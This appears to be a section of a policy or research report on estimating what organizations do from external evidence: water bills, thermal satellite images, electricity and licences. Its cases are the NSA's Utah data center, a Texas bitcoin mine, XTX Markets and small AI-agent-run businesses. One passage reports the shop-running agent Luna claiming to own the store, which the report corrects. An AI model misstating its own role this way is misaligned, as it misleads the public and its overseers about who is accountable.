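The next step, estimating computing from electricity use, requires information about the hardware. Officials told The Salt Lake Tribune that they had sized the center with Moore's law in mind, expecting computing power to double every year or two. The site's annual water use was almost the same in 2024–25 as in 2021–22, which is consistent with the NSA either keeping its older machines or replacing them with ones that did several times as much work for the same electricity.

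Estimates of the center's storage capacity had the same weakness. KSL's *NSA center may hold less data than expected, blueprints show* reports that Brewster Kahle, the founder of the Internet Archive, assumed 10,000 racks of 1.2 petabytes each, for a total of 12 exabytes (12 billion gigabytes). The internet engineer Paul Vixie allowed more space between racks and less data in each, and arrived at 3 exabytes, according to Dice's *Blueprints Show Limits to NSA Mega Datacenter* (2013). *Capacity of the Utah Data Center* (2013) started from the planned electricity supply and estimated about 8 to 10 exabytes. It noted that Vixie's figure would require more than 10 MW per exabyte, which seemed too much. The electricity supply helped to judge between the estimates only because product data for the storage equipment was available.

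The final inference, from computing to intelligence, is the weakest. Kahle estimated that a year of recordings of every phone call in the United States would fill just over 200 of the 10,000 racks, so the building could hold nearly 50 years of calls or a much shorter period of video. Some of the data may also be copies. Lonny Anderson, then the NSA's chief information officer, told KCUR that the center also served as a backup for the agency's other sites, after a power failure in 2006 had put the NSA out of action for three days. Backup copies use electricity without adding to what the agency knows, and decoding a stored message may take a lot of computing without collecting anything new.

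The committee therefore had good reason to doubt that a water bill could reveal how much intelligence the NSA was collecting. The agency had a better case that changes in water use could reveal changes in activity. Average monthly use was roughly three to five times as high in 2021–22 as in the first bills, which is good evidence that activity at the center had grown, something the NSA had declined to discuss. A foreign intelligence service that also knew which machines the agency had bought could learn more from the same numbers.

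The case's entry in the Utah State Archives' *State Records Committee Decisions & Orders* shows that Carlisle's request included daily water use, but the published figures were monthly. Daily figures would have let an analyst compare days of similar temperature and humidity in different years, which would have removed much of the effect of the weather.

### What photographs of the site add

Although the site's water use was kept secret, its buildings are in plain view of Interstate 15, which carries 145,000 people past them each day. Press photographs show the large coolers outside the data halls, and an analyst could estimate the site's cooling capacity from this equipment, as Epoch AI did at Abilene. When Bamford told KCUR that it was "hard to discern capacity from the outside looking in", he was talking about data storage.

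Only the bills show how much water the NSA used each month, and they also name the customer. The volumes are more useful than the payments, which alone would have suggested steady activity. From July to December 2013, the agency paid about $28,000 a month under a contract with a minimum charge, although it used 6.2 million gallons in one month and about 2.6 million in another.

Images and water bills would be most useful together if the NSA changed its cooling system. In 2022 the agency said it was working to replace some evaporative cooling with dry coolers, which blow air over closed pipes. By 2024–25, its annual water use had fallen by less than 2%. It may have installed few dry coolers, or installed many and also added computers. The bills can't show which, but a sharp image might, because new dry coolers would stand outdoors.

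### Utah's 2026 reporting law

The Utah State Legislature's *Data Center Water Transparency Amendments* (2026), which the governor signed in March 2026, require new large data centers to report their water use. The law applies to sites of at least 10,000 square feet that withdraw 75 acre-feet (24.4 million gallons) or more a year. Operators must give the state an estimate before construction and report actual withdrawals every year once the site is running. The state must publish each site's figure by 1 September. The fine for not reporting is up to $100 a day, or $36,500 a year, which is trivial for a large data center.

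The published law is stronger in one respect than the original proposal, which would have given the public only combined figures that did not identify individual sites. Operators can still ask the state to keep other details confidential, such as plans for treating or reusing water, but not the amount they withdraw.

The law exempts existing data centers, defining a new one as a data center that begins operating on or after 1 July 2026. The Utah Division of Water Rights' *Large Data Center Water Use Reporting* describes a broader exemption that also covers sites where construction began before that date. The difference could matter for Joule's planned campus in Millard County, where builders broke ground in November 2025 and the developer has rights to more than 3 billion gallons of groundwater a year.

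The threshold also excludes sites that use little water, however much electricity they consume. Novva's data center in West Jordan covers 1.5 million square feet and cools its servers with recirculated fluid. The site used 3 million gallons of water in the year to September 2025, two-thirds of it for landscaping. A new site like it would not have to report. A site cooled entirely by evaporation could reach the threshold with only about 5 to 7 MW of heat.

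The NSA's data center uses about five times the threshold amount of water, but it opened too early for the law to apply. Meta's Eagle Mountain site is exempt for the same reason, and in 2018 the city agreed to keep the site's monthly water use confidential, though Meta publishes annual totals. The public still depends on records requests to Bluffdale for the NSA's water use.

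## A Bitcoin mine in Texas and a trading firm in Finland

Outsiders could not tell from the NSA's water bills how much intelligence the agency collected, because they don't know how much computing a piece of intelligence takes. By contrast, anyone who knows how much power a Bitcoin mine uses can estimate its output, because its machines repeat one calculation that takes a known amount of energy. XTX Markets, an algorithmic trading firm, also sells nothing physical, but outsiders can learn almost nothing from its electricity use about how much it trades or earns. People run both businesses, but software makes the price forecasts behind XTX's trades, so XTX is one of the closer stand-ins for an AI-run organization.

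### The picture of Rockdale

In December 2025, SatVu published a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 metres (SatVu, 2025). The image shows differences in heat across rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards. According to SatVu, these differences show which parts of the facility were active and which were dormant.

SatVu gave neither the owner's name nor the date of the image. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Riot Platforms, an American company, has a 700 MW mine in Rockdale. Riot is the likely owner, since SatVu calls the site a mining company's flagship, but Riot's competitor Bitdeer also has a mine there.

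The article also suggests that the image dates from 2023. SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1, worked only from June to December 2023, according to eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu*, and the company launched its replacement on 30 March 2026 (SatVu (2026)). The release describes the picture as showing "near-real-time activity", but the image was probably about two years old.

If the image had been dated, an analyst could have compared the warm buildings with Riot's production for the same month, after allowing for machines that Riot housed for other companies. Rockdale was Riot's only working mine in 2023, because the company did not buy its Kentucky sites or finish the first phase of Corsicana, another Texas site, until 2024.

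### How thermal imaging from orbit works

HotSat cameras record mid-wave infrared, radiation with a wavelength of roughly 3 to 5 micrometres. A surface at 27 °C radiates most strongly near 10 micrometres, but its mid-wave radiation changes faster with temperature, so small temperature differences stand out. At 4 micrometres, a surface at 37 °C gives off about 47% more radiation than one at 27 °C, but only 14% more across all wavelengths.

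The camera records only the outside of a building, so users have to infer what is happening inside from the warmth of roofs, vents and equipment. *Why SatVu* (Saxena, 2026), written for one of the company's investors, overstates what the images show when it claims that they let users "see" inside structures. Air is nearly transparent at most of the wavelengths the camera records, so the warm air leaving a mine barely shows up, although the metal it has heated does.

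The cooling method also affects how hot a mine looks. Riot Platforms' *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, says that some of its machines are air-cooled and others sit in tanks of non-conductive fluid. The fluid's heat leaves through compact coolers, which can look much hotter than the vents of an air-cooled building with the same workload.

Surface material can mislead an analyst too. Concrete gives off about 95% of the radiation that a perfect emitter would at the same temperature, while a bare metal roof might give off 30%. If we ignore reflections, the metal would have to reach about 44 °C to look as bright at 4 micrometres as concrete at 15 °C. A test image of docks in Birkenhead, England, shows dark objects that are probably buildings with metal roofs, according to eoPortal.

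In daylight, the camera also picks up reflected sunlight. At 4 micrometres, a surface at 27 °C that reflects 30% of the sunlight reflects about as much light as it emits. HotSat-2's midnight images should therefore be more useful than its noon images for observing a mine, because they contain no reflected sunlight.

Humid air weakens the signal and clouds block it. If half the nights are cloudy, a satellite that passes over once a night provides about 15 usable images a month, all taken at about the same time of night.

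The timing of the images is a serious limitation at Rockdale because Riot sometimes switches its machines off. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, rewards large customers for using less electricity when supplies are tight. Riot earned $24.7 million in credits for such pauses in the third quarter of 2026, according to 蕃新聞's *Riot與前沿AI實驗室簽910MW、15年租約 長期合約營收達380億美元* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. In summer, Texas's electricity demand usually peaks in the late afternoon and early evening. A mine could shut down during those hours for weeks and still look fully active in every midnight image.

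### What only SatVu claims

SatVu says that, besides showing warm and cool equipment, its images reveal which substations and cooling systems are under load and how energy use shifts over time. When it released the first HotSat-2 pictures in 2026, its chief technology officer said that thermal data could confirm "what is running, when, and at what intensity".

The claim about substations is physically plausible. The heat from a transformer's windings rises with the square of the current, so they give off four times as much at full load as at half load. But a large transformer takes hours to warm up or cool down, and it produces some heat even when it is switched on with nothing connected. A single image therefore gives only a rough idea of the load over the previous few hours.

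There is little evidence that thermal images can measure how intensely a site is operating. SatVu says that one HotSat-2 image shows India's Jamnagar refinery running below full capacity, and *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure*, published by Developments Today, attributes that claim to the company. SatVu published no meter readings to compare with the Rockdale image.

Riot's pauses could provide a good test. A researcher could photograph the mine shortly before and during a shutdown, then compare the change in heat with the change in metered electricity use. A satellite that passes at noon and midnight would rarely be overhead at the right time, but an aircraft or drone could be.

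HotSat-2 began commercial service on 29 June 2026, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026), so customers can now order new pictures of the site.

### From calculations to electricity

Bitcoin miners compete to add blocks of transactions to a public ledger. Their machines run a standard calculation on each candidate block to produce a number called a hash. If the hash is below a target, the miner wins new bitcoin. Otherwise, the machine changes the block slightly and tries again. The software adjusts the target about every two weeks so that the network finds a block every ten minutes on average.

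Each attempt takes about the same amount of energy on a given machine, so a mine's power follows from its speed:

power = calculations per second × energy per calculation.

Miners measure speed in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is a billion billion calculations, or a million terahashes (TH). A network running at 1,000 EH/s on machines that use 20 joules per terahash needs

1,000,000,000 TH/s × 20 J/TH = 20,000,000,000 W = 20 GW.

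This is close to current conditions. Webull puts Riot's 44.4 EH/s of installed machines at about 4.6% of the network in the second quarter of 2026, which implies a total of about 965 EH/s. At 20 joules per terahash, the network would draw 19.3 GW.

The same calculation works for a single company. Riot Platforms' *Riot Announces November 2025 Production and Operations Updates* (2025) gives the average speed of its machines, their efficiency and the number of bitcoin they produced. The power column below is speed multiplied by efficiency.

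| Month | Average speed (EH/s) | Energy use (J/TH) | Calculated power | Bitcoin produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 25.8 | 22.3 | 575 MW | 495 |
| October 2025 | 33.2 | 20.5 | 681 MW | 437 |
| November 2025 | 34.6 | 20.5 | 709 MW | 428 |

Between November 2024 and November 2025, Riot's calculated power rose by 23% while its bitcoin production fell by 14%. Other miners expanded faster, so Riot's share of the network shrank. Electricity use gives a good estimate of the number of calculations, but an analyst also needs the speed of the whole network to estimate how much bitcoin they produce. Anyone can estimate that speed from the current target and the time between blocks.

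### Checking Riot's reports

An outsider can also estimate a mining company's power draw from the bitcoin it produces. Each block currently pays 3.125 new bitcoin plus transaction fees, which are small enough to ignore here. At 144 blocks a day, the network issued about 40,950 bitcoin in the second quarter of 2026. Riot Platforms (2026) reported producing 1,587 of them, or 3.9%. That share of a 965 EH/s network is about 37 EH/s, or 84% of Riot's installed capacity. If the machines still used 20.5 joules per terahash, they drew roughly 770 MW.

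Riot's power bill provides a second estimate. The company spent $73.5 million on electricity for mining in the quarter and received $10.1 million in credits for pausing. In November it had paid 4.0 cents per kilowatt-hour after credits. At that price, the calculation is

$63.4 million ÷ $0.04 per kWh ≈ 1.59 billion kWh

1.59 billion kWh ÷ 2,184 hours ≈ 730 MW.

The two estimates differ by only about 5%, but they are not fully independent, because Riot supplied the bitcoin count, the efficiency and the bill. The result also depends on the price, since at 4.5 cents the bill would imply only about 645 MW.

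The public ledger alone is not enough to confirm Riot's output, because Riot works through a mining pool. The pool combines many miners' machines and pays Riot for the calculations it contributes, whether or not they win a block. The pool's records, the electricity supplier's meter readings and the accounts of the companies that store Riot's bitcoin would be better evidence.

Even without these records, the power supply limits what Riot could plausibly claim. Its annual report lists 700 MW of developed capacity at Rockdale, 400 MW at Corsicana and about 137 MW in Kentucky. Together, these 1,237 MW could support at most about 60 EH/s at 20.5 joules per terahash. Riot could not reach 100 EH/s without much more efficient machines or more electricity.

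The company-wide figures are much less informative about Rockdale. The other sites could have used up to 537 MW of the 709 MW in November 2025, so Rockdale's machines could have drawn anything from about 170 to 700 MW. A thermal image showing half of Rockdale's buildings cold would narrow this range considerably if the analyst knew how many machines each building held.

Even a perfect estimate of Riot's output would not be enough to calculate its income. In the third quarter of 2026 the company produced 16% more bitcoin than a year earlier, according to 蕃新聞, but its mining revenue dropped from $160.8 million to $116 million because the average bitcoin price fell from $114,361 to $70,855.

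### AI tenants at the mine

Part of Rockdale has already switched from mining to data center work. The chip designer AMD leased 25 MW of IT power there in January 2026, and Riot delivered the last of it in May. AMD's computers occupy the existing buildings F and G, according to MarketBeat's *Riot Platforms Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Riot is preparing another 25 MW for AMD. The company eventually intends to convert the site's full 700 MW for data center tenants, according to The Energy Mag's *Riot Stock Jumps 12% as AMD Deal Anchors Texas AI Data Center* (2026).

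Heat alone could not reveal this change, because the heat a site gives off depends on how much power it uses, not on the type of computing. AMD's first 25 MW is also less than 4% of the site's capacity and sits inside existing buildings, so little would look different from above.

The timing of the heat might be more informative. Miners can stop at short notice and lose only the bitcoin they would have earned, whereas a data center tenant usually wants its computers available all the time. If most of Rockdale cooled down during a grid shortage while two buildings stayed warm, those two would probably not be mining. Backup generators would be another clue, since a company paid to switch its machines off has little reason to buy them.

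A larger tenant will be easier to spot. In August, Riot announced a 20-year lease for 191 MW of IT power with what it called a leading frontier AI lab. Riot is constructing a building for the lab on cleared land, using the site's existing grid connection, according to AllMind's *Q2 2026 Riot Platforms Inc Earnings Call* (2026). The first half is due in December 2027 and the rest by June 2028. At a PUE of 1.3, this building and AMD's 50 MW would need about 313 MW, leaving at most 387 MW for mining. Optical images should show the new building going up, and thermal images might later show some mining buildings going cold.

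Images would not identify the tenant, an AI lab. Riot did not name it, but Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that it was Anthropic, according to Ask Fuzz's *Anthropic secures $9.1B AI deal with Riot Platforms*.

After the move to AI, electricity use also no longer tracks Riot's own output. In November 2026 Riot leased 910 MW at Corsicana to the same lab. 蕃新聞 reports that the tenant will pay rent on the full 910 MW however much it uses. Once the buildings are in service, Riot would therefore earn the same from them whether they are hot or cold.

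### XTX's campus in Kajaani

XTX Markets uses machine learning to forecast the prices of more than 53,000 shares, bonds, currencies and other financial instruments. It reports trading $250 billion a day with 300 employees. Its research cluster has over 25,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip used for most AI work.

Until recently, XTX rented space for its computing. In January 2025 it announced its own campus in Kajaani, Finland, saying its needs had outgrown the available leasing options (XTX Markets, 2025). The firm owns 478 acres (193 hectares) there and plans to invest more than €1 billion. The first building has 15,000 square metres of floor space, with three data halls, cooling and electrical equipment, a warehouse and offices for 50 people. It has an IT capacity of 22.5 MW, more than twice the capacity at which satellites reliably detect a data center.

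According to announcements by the Finnish builder YIT, construction of the second building began in 2025. By March 2026 its shell was complete and YIT had a contract for the interior. In June, YIT (2026) announced an agreement to build the shell of a third building, with work due to start that summer. The partners did not disclose the price.

XTX originally planned five buildings, which would provide 112.5 MW if all were the same size. Press reports quoted by Data Center Dynamics put the full campus at 250 MW, so the later buildings would have to be much larger. When XTX began the second building, it said its long-term plans were under review because of proposed changes to Finland's electricity tax, according to BeBeez's *XTX Markets taps YIT to build third Finnish data center* (2026).

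XTX does not say which GPUs it uses. Nvidia's standard server with eight H100 chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so if the whole cluster consisted of these, the calculation would be

25,000 ÷ 8 = 3,125 servers

3,125 × 10.2 kW ≈ 32 MW.

With the previous generation of Nvidia servers, the total would be closer to 20 MW. Cooling, storage and networking would add to either figure. At 32 MW, the first building could hold about 70% of the cluster.

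An observer could overestimate XTX's growth. If the firm moves GPUs from rented data centers to Kajaani, its visible footprint will grow by tens of megawatts even without buying more. Satellite images would show the new building warming up, but not the emptier racks in data centers that XTX shares with other tenants.

Kajaani's location makes the site harder to monitor. The town has only about four hours of daylight in late December, which limits optical imagery. XTX also wouldn't have large water bills for cooling, because it uses the cold outside air.

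The firm has offered to give its waste heat to the town. If it does, less heat will leave through the coolers, and the buildings may look less active from orbit. But the heating network's records could show how much heat the data center supplies, much as Bluffdale's water bills showed how much water the NSA used.

### Why electricity does not reveal trading

XTX trades $250 billion a day and has an estimated 32 MW of computing power, which works out to about 3 kilowatt-hours per million dollars traded. This ratio has no physical basis, unlike the energy needed for a bitcoin calculation, because an order for $10 million of shares takes about as much computing as an order for $1,000. Trading could double on a volatile day without the firm adding any GPUs.

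Much of the research computing produces no immediate trades. Researchers train forecasting models on past prices, compare them and discard the ones that don't work. A failed experiment can use as much electricity as a successful one. A model may also keep making the same number of forecasts after it stops being profitable.

Electricity use also reveals nothing about the firm's positions, which are what it currently owns or owes, such as a million shares or an obligation to deliver euros. Buying a share takes the same computing as selling it, although the two trades leave the firm exposed to opposite price movements.

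XTX's own figures show that computing equipment and trading are only loosely connected. In January 2025 it reported 650 petabytes of storage, and its website now lists more than 1,000. Over the same period, its published trading volume stayed at $250 billion and its GPU count at "over 25,000". The volume and GPU figures are rounded and may hide real changes, but the increase in storage would have been a poor predictor of trading volume.

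The campus is still useful evidence about the firm's investment plans. A half-finished building left untouched for a year would suggest that the firm had changed its plans, though electricity tax could be the cause as easily as a fall in profits.

### Towers between Chicago and New Jersey

Some trading firms leave visible traces of how they trade. The main American futures market runs on computers in Aurora, near Chicago, while the large stock exchanges have theirs in New Jersey, about 1,180 kilometres away. Prices in the two places affect each other, so a firm that learns of a change first can trade before its competitors react.

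Microwaves in air travel about 50% faster than light in optical fibre. The shortest possible one-way times are

fibre: 1,180 km ÷ 200,000 km/s = 5.9 milliseconds

microwave: 1,180 km ÷ 299,700 km/s ≈ 3.9 milliseconds.

Trading firms and specialist network companies set up chains of microwave dishes between the markets to save those two milliseconds. The signal must pass from one tower to the next because microwaves travel in straight lines and the Earth curves. A route needs about two dozen towers if they are 50 kilometres apart. Operators keep the chain as straight as possible because detours add time.

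Sharp optical images can show a tower and sometimes its dishes, but the operator's licences give more detail. The Federal Communications Commission publishes the licence holder's name, the location of each transmitter, and the direction and frequency of its signal. An analyst can join the links end to end to map a route and calculate how fast it is. The licence may be in the name of an obscure subsidiary or a network company with many customers, so identifying the firm that uses the route can take further research.

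A route shows that someone was willing to pay for speed between two markets, but not how much they traded, because the dishes look the same whether they carry a thousand messages a day or a billion.

XTX's campus serves a different purpose. Kajaani is about 2,100 kilometres from London, and a signal takes at least 10 milliseconds to travel between them through fibre. Servers that have to react quickly need to be close to the exchanges. According to Data Center Dynamics, a job listing suggests XTX is in more than 50 data centers around the world. The equipment that sends its orders is probably spread among these sites, where it would use very little of each building's power.

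### Records that document the trades

Exchanges keep the most direct evidence of trading. Their systems record every order, change, cancellation and completed trade, usually with a timestamp accurate to a fraction of a millisecond. Clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee many trades, also record each member's positions.

Regulators collect much of this information. In the United States, the Consolidated Audit Trail follows orders for shares and options from placement to completion. European Union rules require investment firms to report trades in most financial instruments by the end of the next working day. These reports include the price, quantity, buyer and seller, and identify which person or algorithm within the firm was responsible for the investment decision. They could therefore show that an algorithm made an AI-run firm's trading decisions, which satellites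 cannot detect.

EU transaction reports leave out ordinary currency trades for immediate delivery, a large market in which XTX is active. XTX trades across 35 countries, so any one regulator is likely to see only part of the $250 billion. Most of the data is also confidential, so the public's best evidence of the firm's profit is the annual accounts that its British companies file, which appear months after the year ends.

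## Shops and software firms run by AI agents on rented computers

The closest existing examples of AI-run organizations are much smaller than XTX, where software forecasts prices but people run the firm. They are a gift shop in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and three online businesses whose owner keeps their names private. AI agents make most of the daily decisions at each of them. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as comparing suppliers, placing an order and paying for it.

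### Luna's gift shop

Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, began with a vending machine in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Within a year it had moved on to a shop and a café, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. For the shop, Andon Market, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and put an agent called Luna in charge of starting a profitable business there. Luna had $100,000 to spend, a payment card and a connection to the internet. The shop opened in April 2026.

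Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). It watches the shop through security cameras and deals with suppliers by email and phone.

People do the physical work. Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. The workers greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). They don't always handle sales. When an SFGATE reporter tried to buy a can of soda, the clerk had to send him to a telephone to order from Luna, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes several press accounts of visits.

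Accounts differ on how much Luna runs. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune in June that the company's agents run businesses without any human decision-makers. In August, Andon Labs dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, on Luna's recommendation. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It recommended dismissal after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. People at the company reviewed the recommendation before carrying it out. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist.

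The shop still fits the definition of an AI-run organization, because Luna makes most of the decisions about stock, prices and suppliers. But Petersson's description is overstated, at least where jobs are at stake.

Luna has not made a profit. Shortly after the opening, it predicted that it would make one within three months, but the founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By September, the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model. The balance was falling by about $8,000 a month, and at that rate the rest would last until spring 2027, roughly two years before the lease ends.

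### Mona's café

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened in the same month. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that Mona arranged the electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. Euronews (2026) reports that it also designed the menu, interviewed applicants and decided whom to hire. Human baristas make the drinks and receive Mona's instructions on Slack, often outside working hours.

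Mona made some poor decisions. Andon Labs, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, 3,000 nitrile gloves and 6,000 napkins. The police sent back its first application for outdoor seating, which included a sketch of a street Mona had never seen. Willison objects that such mistakes waste the time of people who never agreed to take part in the experiment.

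Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, the bill for Mona's tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for, was at least as large as the café's revenue.

### Steve's three online businesses

Skyfall AI, a San Francisco company, launched Steve, an agent system for running online businesses such as subscription software, on 9 November 2026. Skyfall had bought three small businesses to test it. Steve, whose first version is called Steve-001, consists of specialist agents that share a model of how customers, revenue and costs affect one another. They use it to forecast the results of an action, such as an advertising campaign, and later compare the forecast with what happened.

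A human owner sets the goals and limits. Before Steve acts, a separate program checks the type of decision, the money involved and the effect on customers. The program then allows the action, allows it and notifies the owner, requests the owner's approval, or blocks it. For example, an owner could let Steve issue refunds of up to $30 automatically and require approval for larger ones.

In *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that one business increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another was still 3% below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to judge. All the figures come from Skyfall. The company measures the first business's growth over the last quarter but says only that Steve had been running it for "over two months", so some of the growth may have come before Steve took over. Skyfall says the second business had been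 losing revenue for five years and has now stabilized.

Skyfall plans to publish a dashboard for each business, showing its goals, results and the agents' decisions, but under an invented name and without identifying details. Readers will be able to follow what Steve reports but not check it against customers, company registers or payment records.

### What an outsider would see

From the street, the shop and the café look like any others. Axios compared Andon Market to an ordinary boutique, and Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) described the café as similarly ordinary.

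| Business | Visible from outside | Likely external records |
|---|---|---|
| Andon Market | Storefront, staff, customers, deliveries | Lease, employment and tax records, card payments, suppliers' invoices |
| Stockholm café | Storefront, baristas, customers, deliveries | Food and seating permits, electricity contract, wholesalers' accounts, labour inspection |
| Skyfall's three businesses | Nothing known | Company registration, customers' payments, bills for web hosting and AI models |

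Satellite images would add very little information about a shop. A shop 8 metres wide and 15 metres deep covers about ten pixels in a HotSat thermal image, and if there are flats upstairs, the image shows the roof above them. A satellite that passes once or twice a day would also miss most of the customers.

Someone across the street could learn much more by counting customers. SFGATE's reporter found no other customers in Andon Market on a sunny weekday afternoon. About an hour into a shift, the clerk who spoke to IEEE Spectrum had seen two people come in, and neither had bought anything. Screens inside the shop also show visitors its sales to the dollar. An observer who counted five customers on a day when the screens showed hundreds of sales would know that something was wrong.

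Deliveries are a less reliable guide to sales. At ten sales a day and one napkin per sale, the 6,000 napkins would last the café 600 days. An observer who judged the café by its deliveries that week would have thought it much busier than it was.

Records can also correct an AI agent's claims about its business. Luna told Sherwood News that it owned and operated Andon Market. "Operated" is a reasonable summary of its role, but Andon Labs holds the lease and employs the staff. A property register or payslip would name the company rather than the agent, but could not show that an agent had set the prices or chosen the stock.

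Petersson told Fortune that AI agents might be able to run a company like Walmart in about two years. Such a company's stores, warehouses and lorries are already easy to see from orbit, so seeing them would not show whether people or AI agents were in charge.

Skyfall's three businesses have no known shopfront. They sell software, and their sales, customer service and advertising are all online. Skyfall has a headquarters in San Francisco and a research office in Toronto, but these house the people who develop Steve. Neither office would have to look different from outside if Steve doubled a business's revenue or bankrupted it. BetaKit reported that Skyfall would offer any workers at the companies it bought a "generous departure package", so an acquisition could remove a company's last physical trace, a staffed office.

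### How much electricity the agents use

The agents' decisions do require computing. Each time an agent has to interpret a message or choose an action, it calls a language model in a data center. Suppose that a business makes 10,000 calls a day, or one every nine seconds, and each uses 1 watt-hour of electricity:

10,000 × 1 Wh = 10 kWh a day

10 kWh ÷ 24 hours ≈ 0.42 kW.

That is about as much as a large glass-door drinks fridge uses. For a café with fewer than ten sales a day, 10,000 calls would be more than 1,000 per sale, so the assumption may well be too high.

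One watt-hour per call is a round number. Ostrovsky's estimate of 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word prompt gives 0.25 kW, but an agent's calls are often longer. Luna, for example, may have to read earlier emails, stock lists and its own notes before it answers a supplier. The last column below therefore assumes 10 watt-hours per call.

| Calls a day | At 0.6 Wh each | At 1 Wh each | At 10 Wh each |
|---|---|---|---|
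| 10,000 | 0.25 kW | 0.42 kW | 4.2 kW |
| 1 million | 25 kW | 42 kW | 420 kW |
| 100 million | 2.5 MW | 4.2 MW | 42 MW |

The café's finances offer a rough check. If nine customers spend $10 each and Mona's tokens cost the same amount, the café pays about $33,000 a year for its model. Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power comes to $38 per watt, of which $26 goes on servers and networks and $12 on land and construction. A company that wanted to recover this over five years would have to charge at least $7.60 per watt each year:

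$33,000 ÷ $7.60 per watt ≈ 4,300 W.

The café's payments could therefore support at most about 4.3 kW of computing equipment, unless the provider was selling below cost. The true figure is probably lower, because the price of a model also has to cover electricity, staff and research. By the same method, if Andon Market had spent its entire $40,000 loss on model calls in five months, it could have paid for about 13 kW.

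At 100 times the original use, the business would draw 42 kW, about a third of the power of one Nvidia GB200 rack. At 10,000 times, or 100 million calls a day, it would draw 4.2 MW, enough to run about 30 racks and equal to 4% of the power of one building at Abilene. A business that size could be a substantial company and still use only a small part of someone else's data hall.

Higher electricity use would not necessarily mean more business. During a website update at one of Skyfall's companies, a growth agent assigned a task to an engineering agent, which sent it straight back. They kept passing it back and forth because neither took responsibility and one lacked the access needed to do the work. Each exchange used computing power without advancing the update. Steve eventually changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes.

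### The tenant problem at Colossus 2

The heat from an agent's model calls leaves a data center owned by another company, and a business like Andon Market may not even be a tenant there. If Andon Labs pays Anthropic by the token, as most users of such models do, it doesn't rent any particular chips. Anthropic itself often rents computing from other companies.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic as one of three users of the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis. The others are Cursor, which makes a programming tool, and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. SpaceXAI is also listed as the owner of the chips. *Colossus 2* does not give each user's share, so Anthropic's could be anywhere from a few megawatts to most of the site's 946 MW of IT power.

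Some of Luna's calls may have run at the site since June 2026, when Anthropic was due to start using it. At 0.42 kW, Luna would account for about one part in 2.3 million of the site's IT power.

Epoch AI estimates that the site's IT power rose from 490 MW in early April to 946 MW in mid-June. Images showed new cooling equipment and gas turbines, and SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing gave the number of processors. But Epoch AI's evidence of Anthropic's and Cursor's involvement comes from news of their agreements with SpaceX. The cooling equipment doesn't show who uses the chips, because SpaceXAI would have needed the same equipment if it had kept all the new chips for its own chatbot, Grok.

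Customers can also change AI suppliers without leaving a visible trace. Andon Labs could switch Luna from Claude to Gemini by changing its software, which would move the electricity use from Anthropic's data centers to Google's without anyone having to ship chips or turn on more cooling fans. If the customer were large enough for the shift to be noticeable, an observer could mistake the change of supplier for a decline at one company and growth at another.

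Rental agreements are often secret, and even a complete list of a data center's tenants would leave out a company that buys model calls through another firm's account.

### When a company's own site would stand out

An AI-run organization would be easier to find if it had its own data center, as XTX now does. How easy it would be to find depends mainly on the cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of different sizes with ordinary American commercial buildings. The last two columns add the number of calls each site could handle at 1 watt-hour per call and the site's approximate cost at Epoch AI's rate.

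| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Calls a day | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | 2.4 million | $4 million |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 24 million | $38 million |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 240 million | $380 million |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Many large cooling units | 2.4 billion | $3.8 billion |

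A 100 kW site has packaged air-conditioning units of the same general kind as 43% of American commercial buildings. Only 3% have central chillers like those of a 1 MW site, but these buildings tend to be large and contain 19% of all commercial floor space. Hospitals and supermarkets are typical examples.

A 10 MW data center is conspicuous because it may have a row of cooling towers, even though its building needs only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Smaller data centers rarely have towers because towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW.

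The test behind the 10 MW limit supports this explanation. Joshua Clymer, a researcher, built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. It identified every site above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to show exactly where detection becomes unreliable, and an intelligence agency might do better.

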